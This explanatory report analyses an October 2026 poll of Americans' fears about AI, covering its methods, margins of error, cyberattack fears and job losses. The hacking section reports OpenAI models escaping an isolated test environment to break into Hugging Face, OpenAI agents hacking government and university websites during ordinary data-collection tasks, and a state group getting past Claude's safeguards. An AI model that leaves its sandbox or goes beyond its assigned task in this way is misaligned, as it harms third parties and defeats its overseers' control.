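# The AI harms Americans fear: findings of the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll

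## The poll, its questions and what a "high risk" answer means

In October 2026 ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 American adults what they expect from the growth of artificial intelligence (AI). A majority saw a high risk of each of these harms: AI hacking secure computer systems, many jobs disappearing, people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and economic inequality rising. One in three saw a high risk of human extinction. About as many saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, and fewer saw a big chance of the other benefits the poll asked about, such as many new jobs.

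Ipsos asked the AI questions as part of a longer national survey, conducted from October 9 to 13, about three weeks before the midterm elections for Congress. AI was already an issue in national politics. Technology leaders had warned of the threat it posed and called for steps to slow it down before it outsmarts humans. President Donald Trump had called such warnings a "hoax". On September 29, he met several industry leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. ABC News published the AI results on October 21 in Emily Guskin's article *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

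### The results

ABC reported results for five harms and four benefits. For each harm, it gave the share of adults who answered "high risk", the top answer on the scale. For each benefit, it gave the share who saw a "big chance", also the top answer. The New Jersey station WOND Radio (2026) carried ABC's article in full.

| Consequence of the growth of AI | Top answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
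| AI hacking secure computer systems | High risk | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | High risk | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | High risk | 62% |
| Increasing economic inequality | High risk | 54% |
| Human extinction | High risk | 33% |
| Making everyday tasks easier | Big chance | 34% |
| US dominance in AI technology | Big chance | 30% |
| Making people more productive | Big chance | 20% |
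| Creating many new jobs | Big chance | 13% |

The descriptions in the table follow ABC's paraphrase, which may differ from the wording respondents saw on their screens. Within each group, the rows are sorted from the largest share to the smallest, which may not match the order of the questionnaire. Ipsos often shuffles the items in a list so that no item always comes first.

The questions asked before the AI questions may also have affected the answers. The October poll's topline, which gives each question's wording and overall results, shows that the interview opened with the elections (Ipsos, 2026). Respondents gave their voting plans and their choice for the House of Representatives, then chose between a Democratic Congress that would act as a check on Trump and a Republican one that would support his agenda. Next, they said which party they trusted more on seven or eight topics, which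 included AI for half of the respondents. This opening could have put people in a partisan frame of mind before they reached the AI questions, and so widened the differences between the parties. The size of any such effect is unknown. Measuring it would take a second group of respondents who got the AI questions first.

Respondents also judged AI overall, with 57% calling it bad for society and 42% calling it good. The 15-point gap comes entirely from those with the strongest views, as 17% chose "extremely bad" and only 2% chose "extremely good". Moderate critics and moderate supporters each made up about 40% of respondents.

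Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI is good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. Again, more people chose "extremely bad" (15%) than "extremely good" (3%), but more chose a milder "good" answer (47%) than a milder "bad" one (34%). Some people evidently think AI is harmful to the country but useful to themselves. The poll also found, as WOND Radio reported, that 66% opposed building new data centers in the United States. These are the large computing facilities that run AI.

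### How Ipsos chose and weighted the respondents

Ipsos interviewed respondents online through its KnowledgePanel, a standing group of survey takers. The panel is probability-based, which means Ipsos draws home addresses at random from across the country and invites the people who live there to join. It then draws the sample for each poll from the panel's members. Many cheaper online polls rely on people who sign up by themselves, often for the rewards. The usual calculation of sampling error requires knowing each person's chance of being in the sample, and that chance is unknown when people volunteer.

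Ipsos gives members without internet access a tablet and a connection. This matters more than usual for a poll about AI, because a survey of only people already online would miss the adults with the least exposure to the technology.

The three partners had run a similar poll in April, and Ipsos (2026) described the procedure in its topline. Ipsos invited 3,860 panel members and completed 2,560 interviews, about two for every three invitations, in English and Spanish. Members usually receive points worth about $1 for a survey. Ipsos removed 75 respondents who had skipped at least half of their questions or whose interviews were among the fastest 1%. The completion rate counts only people who had already joined the panel, so it looks high for a modern poll. It leaves out households that ignored or declined the original invitation to join, and these may differ from the ones that accepted.

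A random sample never matches the population exactly, since some kinds of people answer more readily than others. Ipsos corrects for this with weights, which make each person's answers count for more or less than one person's. In April, men under 30 made up 7.3% of the interviews but 10.1% of American adults, so each counted, on average, for about 1.4 people. Women aged 60 and over made up 19.6% of the interviews but 16.7% of adults, so each counted for about 0.85. Ipsos also matched the sample to the population on race and ethnicity, education, region, household income, language among Hispanic adults, party identification and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Most of the population figures came from the Census Bureau. The largest single correction was for people who had not voted in 2024 or would not say how they voted, who made up 33.8% of the April interviews and 40.9% of the sample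 after weighting.

A rough calculation suggests that such corrections change the results on AI very little. Weighting raised adults under 30 from 15% of the April interviews to 20% of the final sample. In October, 65% of that age group called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. If October's interviews had the same imbalance, shifting five percentage points of the sample from the older group to the younger one would raise the national figure by 0.6 of a point (5% of the 12-point gap).

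A more serious limit is that the weights correct only for the traits on the list. If people who distrust technology are less willing to join an online panel than others of the same age, education and party, the poll would understate the country's fears about AI, and the weights would not correct the error. The poll could also overstate those fears, for instance if the heaviest users of AI were less willing to take surveys. Ipsos cautions in the October topline that chance in sampling is only one reason polls differ.

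### The margin of error

For the full sample the poll has a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2 points. This is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample, here at 95% confidence. If Ipsos drew a hundred samples in the same way and put such a range around each result, about 95 of the ranges would contain the figure for the whole adult population. For a simple random sample the formula is:

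margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

In this formula, p is the share of respondents who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people asked the question. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much a result would vary from one sample to the next. The factor 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where 95% of the area lies within 1.96 standard errors of the center. Since p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, pollsters calculate the margin for an even split and quote that figure for the whole poll. Results near 0% or 100% have smaller margins. For the 2% who called AI extremely good for society, the formula gives about half a point.

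With p at 0.5 and n at 2,545, the fraction under the root is 0.25 / 2,545, or about 0.000098. Its square root is 0.0099, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0194, or 1.94 points. The rest of the published 2-point margin comes from weighting. Counting some people's answers more than others' makes a sample's estimates less precise, and pollsters express this loss as a "design effect". In April Ipsos put it at 1.07, which multiplies the margin by the square root of 1.07, about 1.034. Multiplying October's 1.94 points by the same factor gives the 2 points that Ipsos published.

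Ipsos asked some questions of only a random half of the respondents, which lets a pollster cover more subjects without a longer interview. In October, each half sample had between 1,271 and 1,274 people. For 1,271 people, the formula gives a margin of error of 2.75 points, which the design effect raises to 2.8. Halving the sample makes the margin about 1.4 times as large (the square root of 2). ABC's article doesn't specify which questions went to a half sample, so 2.8 points is the safer margin for any single figure in the table.

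Comparing two figures takes another step, because chance affects both of them. If the figures come from two separate groups of people, the margin for the difference between them is:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂ )

More Americans see a high risk of hacking (73%) than of job losses (65%), and sampling error is very unlikely to explain the 8-point difference. If each figure came from a different half sample, the margin of error for the difference would be 3.7 points, including the design effect. If the same people answered both questions, the margin would depend on how their answers to the two are correlated, but it would stay below 5 points even in the least favorable case.

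The poll doesn't show which answer is more common among Americans, the 33% for human extinction or the 34% for easier everyday tasks. The two figures differ by 1 point. By the same formula, the margin for that difference is about 3.8 points with two half samples, and would be about 2.7 if each figure had come from a separate group the size of the full sample. Rounding alone could produce most of the difference, since shares of 33.4% and 33.6% would be printed as 33% and 34%. ABC News describes the two as roughly the same share.

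The comparison of jobs (65%) with decision-making (62%) falls between those two cases. The 3-point gap is slightly larger than the margin of error for two full-size groups (2.7 points) but smaller than the margin for two half samples (3.9 points), so the poll doesn't clearly show which ranks higher.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. If October's sample had the same makeup as April's, it included about 380 adults under 30 and about 740 Democrats. The margin would be about 5 points for the young adults and a little under 4 for the Democrats, rising to about 7 and 5 on questions put to only half the sample. A difference of 4 or 5 points between age groups or parties may therefore be due to chance, although the same difference between two figures for the whole country would usually be real.

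### What the answer includes and leaves out

The margin of error covers uncertainty about how many people would choose an answer, but not about what they mean by it, which is probably a larger problem for the harms on this list.

"High risk" is the top answer, and the published percentages leave out everyone who chose a lower one. While 33% called extinction a high risk, the other 67% may include people who see a moderate risk as well as people who see none. For two of the benefits, ABC also reported the bottom answer, which gives an idea of how many people may fall in between. On whether AI would make people more productive, 20% saw a big chance and 38% saw little or no chance, leaving 42% who gave a middle answer or skipped the question. For the creation of many new jobs, that share was 35%.

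Two harms can have the same share of "high risk" answers even when the public views them very differently, because that share doesn't show how many people chose the middle answer. If 33% of people call one harm a high risk, 60% a moderate risk and 7% no risk, while the split for a second harm is 33%, 20% and 47%, a table of top answers would show 33% for both. Yet nearly everyone sees at least a moderate risk in the first harm, and almost half the public sees none in the second. The share choosing the top answer also depends on how many answers a pollster offers. If one poll has "very high risk" above "high risk" and another does not, different shares of people will choose the top answer even when opinion is identical. This is a common reason why the results of polls on the same harm seem to conflict.

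The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Insurers and engineers use it for a combination of how probable a harm is and how much damage it would do, but in ordinary speech it can mean either one. Most patients would call an operation high-risk if one in twenty people died from it, even though a patient is far more likely to survive. A respondent who puts the chance of human extinction at one in twenty might answer "high risk" for the same reason. Another respondent might be sure that AI will increase inequality but choose a lower answer because they expect the increase to be small. The 33% of Americans who answered "high risk" for human extinction therefore chose the strongest warning on the scale, but they don't necessarily think extinction is more likely than not. "Big chance" refers more clearly to probability, which is one reason to be cautious when comparing the harms with the benefits.

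In ABC's paraphrase, the items also have no dates, so a person who expects mass unemployment within five years and one who expects it within fifty can give the same answer. "Many jobs" has no number attached. Broad wording suits a general survey, where people have a few seconds for each item and most have no forecast in mind, but it also means that no later event could show whether the 65% were right or wrong.

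Respondents also judged how large certain risks are, which is different from saying how much they worry about them. People who live near a geological fault may rate the risk of an earthquake as high and go months without thinking about it, while other people worry about dangers they know to be remote. Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*, reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans said they were worried about increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023. That figure happens to equal the share who saw a high risk of hacking in the October poll, but it measures a feeling about AI in general rather than a judgment about a single event.

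Ipsos gave respondents a list of five harms, so someone who had never considered whether AI might end the human race could still answer quickly. If asked an open question, such as what troubles them most about AI, people would probably name some of the five harms far more often than others, and might name harms that are not on the list. Lange and Rozen reported that 40% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they use AI regularly, so a good part of the public was probably judging the technology from news coverage, work and what other people had told them rather than from first-hand experience.

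## Hacking of secure computer systems

More Americans saw a high risk of hacking than of any other harm in the poll. ABC News reported the share as 73%, with majorities in every party and age group. Its article doesn't break down the percentages by party or age group, so it is unclear whether the fear is as common among Republicans as among Democrats, or among young adults as among older people.

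### Who would do the hacking

ABC's phrase "AI hacking secure computer systems" can describe two different dangers. Criminals or a foreign state could use AI to break into a bank or a government department faster, or on a larger scale, than their own staff could. An AI system could also break into a computer that nobody told it to attack, for instance to get information it needed to finish a task. Police and sanctions sometimes deter criminals and states, and AI companies can close their accounts. These measures don't restrain software that attacks without instructions. The company that built or runs the software has to deal with that problem, which is part of a wider fear of AI escaping human control.

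The phrase leaves unclear whether respondents feared AI hacking on its own or people using AI to hack. Read literally, it makes AI the hacker, but people also say that drones hit an oil refinery and assume that an army sent them. The phrase is also ABC's paraphrase, and the question respondents saw may have been clearer. Many respondents probably never drew the distinction, since losing their savings would harm them just as much whether or not a person gave the order.

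A poll that Quinnipiac University released nine days before Ipsos began its interviews came closer to separating the two. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) Another 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% gave no opinion. The question covered harm of every kind, not just hacking, and because people had to choose, the results don't show how many worry about both almost equally. Even so, the 73% in the October poll very likely includes large numbers of people worried about each danger.

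### What other polls find

Other pollsters have mostly asked about attacks by people or governments using AI. In the summer of 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults how concerned they were about several AI issues, including "Cyberattacks with AI". Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* gives the full scale of answers. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported that Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, had asked how likely foreign governments were to use AI to attack the United States in the next 20 years. AIPI (2026), a think tank that polls on AI policy, mentioned models that "could help with cyberattacks" in a question about government testing of new models.

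Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026) covers a closely related topic, the security of personal data, and draws on a February 2026 survey. An older poll by the AP-NORC Center and the Pearson Institute, which SC Magazine summarized, asked about cyberattacks without singling out AI.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Stronger answers | All answers on that side |
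|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, October 2026 | AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% high risk | Not reported |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Effect of more AI on the security of their personal information | No stronger answer offered | 71% less secure |
| Gallup, in Semafor, 2025 | Foreign governments using AI to attack the US within 20 years | 43% very likely | Nearly 90% at least somewhat likely |
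| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Cyberattacks with AI | 32% extremely concerned, 26% very concerned | 85% at least somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, in SC Magazine, before 2025 | Cyberattacks on personal data, government agencies, financial institutions and some utilities | About two-thirds very or extremely concerned | Nearly 90% at least somewhat worried |

Much of the spread comes from which answers each pollster counts. On a single Verasight question, 32% were "extremely" concerned, 58% were at least "very" concerned, and 85% were at least "somewhat" concerned. The 58% is probably the closest match to a "high risk" answer, and the October figure is 15 points higher. That gap might reflect a year of news about AI attacks, or the fact that Verasight asked about concern instead of risk.

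Gallup's 43% is lower partly because it refers to a more specific event, an attack by a foreign government on the United States. The word "attack" covers weapons as well as computers.

In Pew's survey, only 3% of Americans thought more AI would make their personal information more secure, while 10% expected little difference and 16% weren't sure. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a similar imbalance in an April Fox News poll, in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. Privacy concerns go beyond hacking, since a company can misuse personal data that nobody has stolen.

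Hacking doesn't come first in every survey. Chapman University asks Americans each year how much they fear a long list of things. In the spring of 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Cyberterrorism ranked below both, though it isn't quite the same fear, as terrorists don't need AI to attack a computer network. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with the October ranking, which compares hacking with only the four other harms that ABC reported. Harm to the political process was not one of them.

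### AI-run attacks before the poll

By October 2026 both kinds of attack had happened. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of people using AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, noticed suspicious activity in September 2025 and spent ten days investigating it. It concluded with high confidence that a group working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases.

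Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic is the main source for these claims, and because it sells AI, it has some interest in showing how capable its product is. But it also admitted in the report that spies got past its safeguards.

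The clearest case of AI attacking without instructions from its operators came in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

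Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack in a supposedly isolated environment. The models got onto the internet and apparently chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, to obtain information they needed for the test. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press story, also reported doubts about how OpenAI presented the incident. OpenAI had told the models to attempt advanced attacks and had switched off some of their safeguards, so the attack is perhaps not very surprising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that investors take stories about dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful, and that OpenAI needs to raise money. These objections are fair, but they don't cast doubt on the break-in, which Hugging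 Face had disclosed before OpenAI's statement.

More cases emerged on September 26, 13 days before Ipsos began its interviews. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reported a new disclosure of unexpected behavior, and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reported that the agents had obtained some data. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI AI agents attempted unauthorized website hacks*, citing The New York Times, reported researchers' account that the agents had been given ordinary data-collection tasks, had struggled to get the information, and had hacked into government and university websites instead. If that account is right, these cases fit the idea of AI hacking by itself better than the Hugging Face break-in does, because nobody had asked for any hacking.

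These incidents fit with systematic tests by Anthropic, which had found before its November 2025 report that the hacking abilities of AI models were doubling every six months. The US government had also begun to treat the matter as a national security issue. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for federal experts to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release.

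### AI and the breaking of codes

A computer system can also become less secure because someone weakens its encryption. A break-in usually exploits a software flaw or a stolen password instead, and leaves the encryption intact.

Breaking a code usually means solving a hard mathematical problem. In RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, a key contains a very large number N, the product of two secret prime numbers:

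N = p × q

Multiplying p and q is easy, but recovering them from their product, N, is extremely hard if N is long enough. Anyone who recovers them can read what the key protects. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a public challenge number of 829 bits (binary digits).

The RSA keys on most websites today are at least 2,048 bits long. By the standard rough formula for the best publicly known factoring method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one. More computers can make up the first difference, but the second would require a new mathematical idea or a powerful quantum computer. AI would therefore endanger 2,048-bit keys mainly by helping someone find such an idea.

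Cryptographers have designed methods to resist quantum computers, many of them based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published two lattice-based standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Officials in the United States and Britain advise organizations to replace older encryption with methods of this kind. Nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard, so a new mathematical idea could weaken these standards too.

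### Whether defenders gain as much

An AI model can use the same skills to break into a system or to help its owner find weaknesses. Thickstun made this point about the Hugging Face attack, and AI companies use it to explain why they release such models. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI argued that advanced models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and fix them at machine speed. Anthropic used Claude to analyze the huge amounts of data in its espionage investigation. Hugging Face detected and analyzed the July intrusion largely with its own AI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for every defender to have broad access to AI.

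All three companies have a commercial interest in wide access to AI, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them. A software company can use AI to check its code before release, while outside attackers often can't see the code. If AI found most flaws at that stage and the company repaired them, attackers would have fewer left to use.

The usual reply is that repairs arrive slowly. After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write and test a repair (a "patch"), and then every owner of an affected computer has to install it. AI speeds up finding flaws and probably writing patches, but it does much less for a hospital that can't switch off its equipment for an update, or for a device whose maker has gone out of business. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they know of it, and they can learn where to look from a published patch.

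A simple calculation shows why faster discovery could make things worse for a while. Once discovery and repair have settled into a steady pace, the number of known flaws still open at any time is:

open flaws = flaws found per month × months needed to repair each one

Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they also speed up repairs. As an invented example, suppose researchers find 10 flaws a month in some widely used software, and owners take an average of two months to install each patch. About 20 known flaws are then unpatched at any time. If AI raises discoveries to 50 a month and patching takes just as long, the number rises to 100. It would fall again as fewer undiscovered flaws remained, unless new code kept adding more.

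Some old systems still use 1,024-bit RSA encryption keys, more than a decade after US government standards ruled them out. Organizations with good security staff will probably gain a lot from AI, while those that rarely update their systems may be worse off. Hugging Face had good security staff and AI to help them, but the intruder still obtained internal data before the company stopped it.

### Why this fear comes first

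Long familiarity with data breaches is the best-supported explanation. In the older AP-NORC poll, taken before any of the AI incidents described above, nearly 90% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about cyberattacks. Respondents in October 2026 could therefore have been extending an existing fear to AI. This evidence is indirect. A proper test would check whether people who have had their data stolen are more likely than others to call AI hacking a high risk.

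Recent news is also a plausible influence, because the September disclosures came shortly before the poll. But news about AI attacks can't have created the worry, because Verasight found 85% of adults concerned about AI cyberattacks more than three months before Anthropic published its espionage report. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September 2026, although the Hugging Face attack happened in between. That question covers much more than hacking, so opinion on hacking could have changed without noticeably affecting the answers. Measuring the effect of the news would require asking the same question about hacking before and after an incident.

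The third possible reason is that hacking has no obvious partisan side. It can harm Democrats and Republicans alike, and neither party defends hackers. The older AP-NORC poll offers some support, since Democrats were only slightly more likely than others to see the Russian government as a major threat to cybersecurity. The parties differ far more on AI as a whole. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. However, the parties also differ on security. Gallup found Republicans more likely to predict that AI would improve national security.

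The majorities in every party are weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than they seem, because an answer that 73% of the public gives will usually have a majority in each party even when the parties differ widely. On economic inequality, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk, a gap of 30 points. The share of all respondents who chose "high risk" was 19 points higher for hacking than for inequality. If each party's figure were also 19 points higher, 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans would see a high risk of hacking, so both parties would have majorities despite the same 30-point gap. The fear of AI hacking crosses party lines, but without each party's percentage for hacking, nobody can tell whether it is any less partisan than the other fears.

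Part of the ranking may reflect how much has to happen for each harm to occur. A whole economy has to change for AI to eliminate many jobs or increase inequality, and millions of people have to change their habits before they lose the ability to decide without AI. A single break-in counts as AI hacking a secure system, and several had made the news by the time Ipsos conducted the poll. Some respondents may have called the risk high simply because it had already happened.

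## The elimination of many jobs

Job losses came second among the five harms, with 65% of Americans seeing a high risk that the growth of AI will eliminate many jobs. ABC News reported that majorities across age, party and income groups gave that answer. Only 13% saw a big chance that AI will also create many jobs, while 52% saw little or no chance. Republicans were a little more hopeful, but only 17% saw a big chance of many new jobs, compared with 9% of Democrats. About 60% of Democrats, 54% of independents and 42% of Republicans saw little or no chance.

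The poll asked about job losses and job gains separately, so respondents didn't have to choose between them. Someone who expects AI to replace most call center workers but also to create many jobs building data centers could answer "high risk" on losses and "big chance" on gains. Those answers wouldn't show whether that person expects total employment to rise or fall.

ABC's article doesn't show how individual respondents combined their answers, but the totals set some minimums. In the poll, 65% of adults saw a high risk of many job losses and 52% saw little or no chance of many new jobs. Those shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% of adults must have held both views. At least 13% (65 minus 52) saw a high risk of losses without dismissing the chance of many new jobs. These minimums ignore sampling error, and the real shares could be much larger.

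A small share of jobs can also count as "many" in an economy with about 160 million workers. American employers lay off or dismiss more than a million people in an ordinary month, but total employment usually grows because other employers are hiring. A respondent could be right that AI will eliminate many jobs even if the country ends up with more jobs than before.

### Polls on the number of jobs

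Most other pollsters ask about AI's net effect on jobs. For *AI Use, September 2025* (2025), Marist Poll asked people to choose between two statements, that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates or that it will eliminate more than it creates. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether advances in AI were likely to lead to fewer job opportunities, more of them, or not much difference. In May, CBS News (2026) and the pollster YouGov asked whether AI would increase, decrease or have no impact on the number of U.S. jobs available.

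Two pollsters asked about a set period. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), published in August from a survey in late June, covers the next 20 years, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers the next 10. The April Fox News poll that Balara reported asked only registered voters, and its question was less specific, asking whether AI helps or hurts job creation.

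| Poll | What respondents judged | Share expecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Number of US jobs over the next 10 years | 79% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Number of US jobs over the next 20 years | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Number of job opportunities for people | 70% |
| Marist Poll, July 2025 | Whether AI eliminates more jobs than it creates | 67% |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Number of jobs available in the US | 65% |
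| Balara, April 2026 | Whether AI helps or hurts US job creation | 56% |

CBS's 65% matches the October figure, but it includes everyone who expected any decrease in jobs. The October figure is the share of people who saw a high risk of many job losses, and it does not measure whether they also expected job gains.

Some of the spread comes from the options each poll gave people with no firm view. Pew let respondents say they weren't sure, and 14% did. Among those who gave another answer, about 83% expected fewer jobs. The CBS results put every respondent under increase, decrease or no effect, so some undecided people may have chosen an answer they didn't hold strongly. That could partly explain why 18% of CBS respondents expected more jobs, compared with 7% at Quinnipiac and 5% at Pew. The CBS poll also used YouGov's panel of volunteers, while Pew recruits at random. Volunteers who click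 through a survey without reading it spread their answers over all the options, which inflates the rare answers most.

The trend is clearer than the level, because the pollsters asked different questions but each repeated its own. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share expecting more fell from 13% to 7%. Pew's figure rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup's fell from 75% to 73% in one year, then rose to 79% the next.

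The most pessimistic age group differs from poll to poll. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z adults (born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, a higher share than in any older generation. In the CBS poll, adults under 30 were the least likely to expect a decrease, at 57%. Pew found almost no difference between people under 30 (73%) and those aged 30 to 64. In Gallup's survey, 75% of adults under 30 expected job losses, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59.

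The margin of error for under-30s in the CBS poll is about 6 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the 24-point gap with Quinnipiac, although the age groups don't match exactly. In its article on the May poll, CBS News (2026) suggested that young people may expect fewer losses because they know AI better. Quinnipiac's results fit badly with that explanation, since Generation Z adults were the most likely to say they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI and were also the most pessimistic about jobs. Pew and Gallup do agree on the direction of change. The share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points at Pew between 2024 and 2026, and Gallup recorded a 13-point rise in a single year.

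Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than about its effect on the economy. In October 2026 the polling company CivicScience asked more than 7,300 adults online about several effects of AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the results as net scores, the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. Faster economic growth scored +10 and the creation of more jobs scored −30.4. Among Fox's respondents, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 35 points on jobs and by 15 points on the national economy. Many Americans seem to expect companies to produce more with fewer workers.

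### Fear for the country and fear for oneself

People are far less worried about their own jobs. Of the 800 employed adults in Quinnipiac's March sample, 10% were very concerned that AI might make their job obsolete and 20% were somewhat concerned, up from 6% and 15% a year earlier. Almost half (48%) weren't concerned at all. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported a similar result from Gallup, though Gallup's question covered all technology, not just AI. It found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than the year before.

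The share drops again when people have to make a prediction. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) gave employed Americans five possible effects of AI on their own job and asked which came closest to their view. Only 6% said AI would replace their job. Another 34% thought AI would improve it by helping with some tasks, 24% thought AI would make it harder or less satisfying, and 34% expected no effect. But when asked about the US economy in the same survey, 67% said AI in workplaces would make things worse for workers by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people to be productive. That answer combines two complaints, so some of the 67% may have been thinking mainly of the pressure.

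Worry about household jobs falls between the two. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of June 3 to 8, Ipsos (2026) asked 4,531 adults about the danger to jobs in their household. According to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*, 53% were worried, 37% were not, and 10% were unsure or didn't answer. Lange and Rozen reported that 61% of Democrats were worried, compared with 47% of Republicans.

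A household figure will normally be higher than a figure for individual workers, because a household can have several workers in it. Suppose each worker has a 30% chance of being someone whose job is a cause for concern. In a home with two workers, the chance that at least one of the jobs is a cause for concern is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51

This is close to the 53% in the poll, though the match is partly luck. Two people who live together often have similar jobs and opinions, which would lower the result, and many households have only one worker or none. Parents may also have been thinking of children who haven't started work yet.

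Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. Psychologists have found this kind of optimism about many risks, from car crashes to divorce. It could well have contributed to these results, but people could give the same answers without being too optimistic. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted job losses would be right, and nine in ten workers could also be right in expecting to keep their jobs.

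Even if only the 6% in the Ipsos survey turned out to be right, nearly 10 million of about 160 million workers would lose their jobs. Few economists would hesitate to call that "many" jobs. American payrolls shrank by about the same proportion between early 2008 and early 2010, during the Great Recession and its aftermath. Some of the 10 million would find other work, as many people did after that recession.

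People also know much more about their own work than about other people's. A nurse or an electrician can name the parts of the job that software can't do, but has to judge the prospects of programmers and translators from the news. Quinnipiac's results offer some support for this. White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer job opportunities in general (71% and 73%), but white-collar workers were more likely to be concerned about their own jobs (32% compared with 22%). That difference is only slightly larger than chance could produce in a sample of that size. White-collar workers were also much more likely to be using AI at work (49% compared with 18%), so they had better reason to wonder how much of their job it could take over.

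Timing may also matter. A 60-year-old accountant can believe that AI will do most accounting in 20 years and still feel safe, because they will have retired by then.

### How AI removes and adds jobs

A job usually consists of several tasks. A translator, for example, drafts text, checks it, researches technical terms and talks to clients. AI that can write a good draft takes over one of these tasks and leaves the others, at least at first. The translator then needs less time per document, so fewer translators can handle the same number of documents.

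The number of documents may not stay the same, however. If each one takes less work, it costs less to produce, and competition between translation companies will tend to bring down the price. At a lower price customers order more, including translations they would never have paid for before. Employment depends on which change is larger:

workers needed = documents sold / documents per worker

An invented example shows how the outcome can go either way. Suppose 1,000 translators each complete 100 documents a month, for a total of 100,000. Customers pay $100 per document, of which $80 goes to the translator and $20 covers other costs. AI then starts writing the first drafts, which halves the time a translator spends on each document, so each translator completes 200 a month. Translators can now earn the same monthly pay at $40 per document. Adding $5 for the AI and the same $20 for other costs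 brings the price to $65.

Economists measure customers' response with the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 2 means, roughly, that a 1% cut in price increases sales by 2%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then:

documents sold = 100,000 × (65 / 100)^(−elasticity)

| Elasticity of demand | Documents sold per month | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sales don't change) | 100,000 | 500 |
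| 0.5 | 124,000 | 620 |
| 1 | 154,000 | 770 |
| 1.6 | 199,000 | About 1,000 |
| 2 | 237,000 | 1,180 |

Because each translator now completes twice as many documents, sales have to double to keep all 1,000 employed, which requires an elasticity of demand of about 1.6. If demand is less elastic than that, some translators lose their jobs even though people buy more translations than before.

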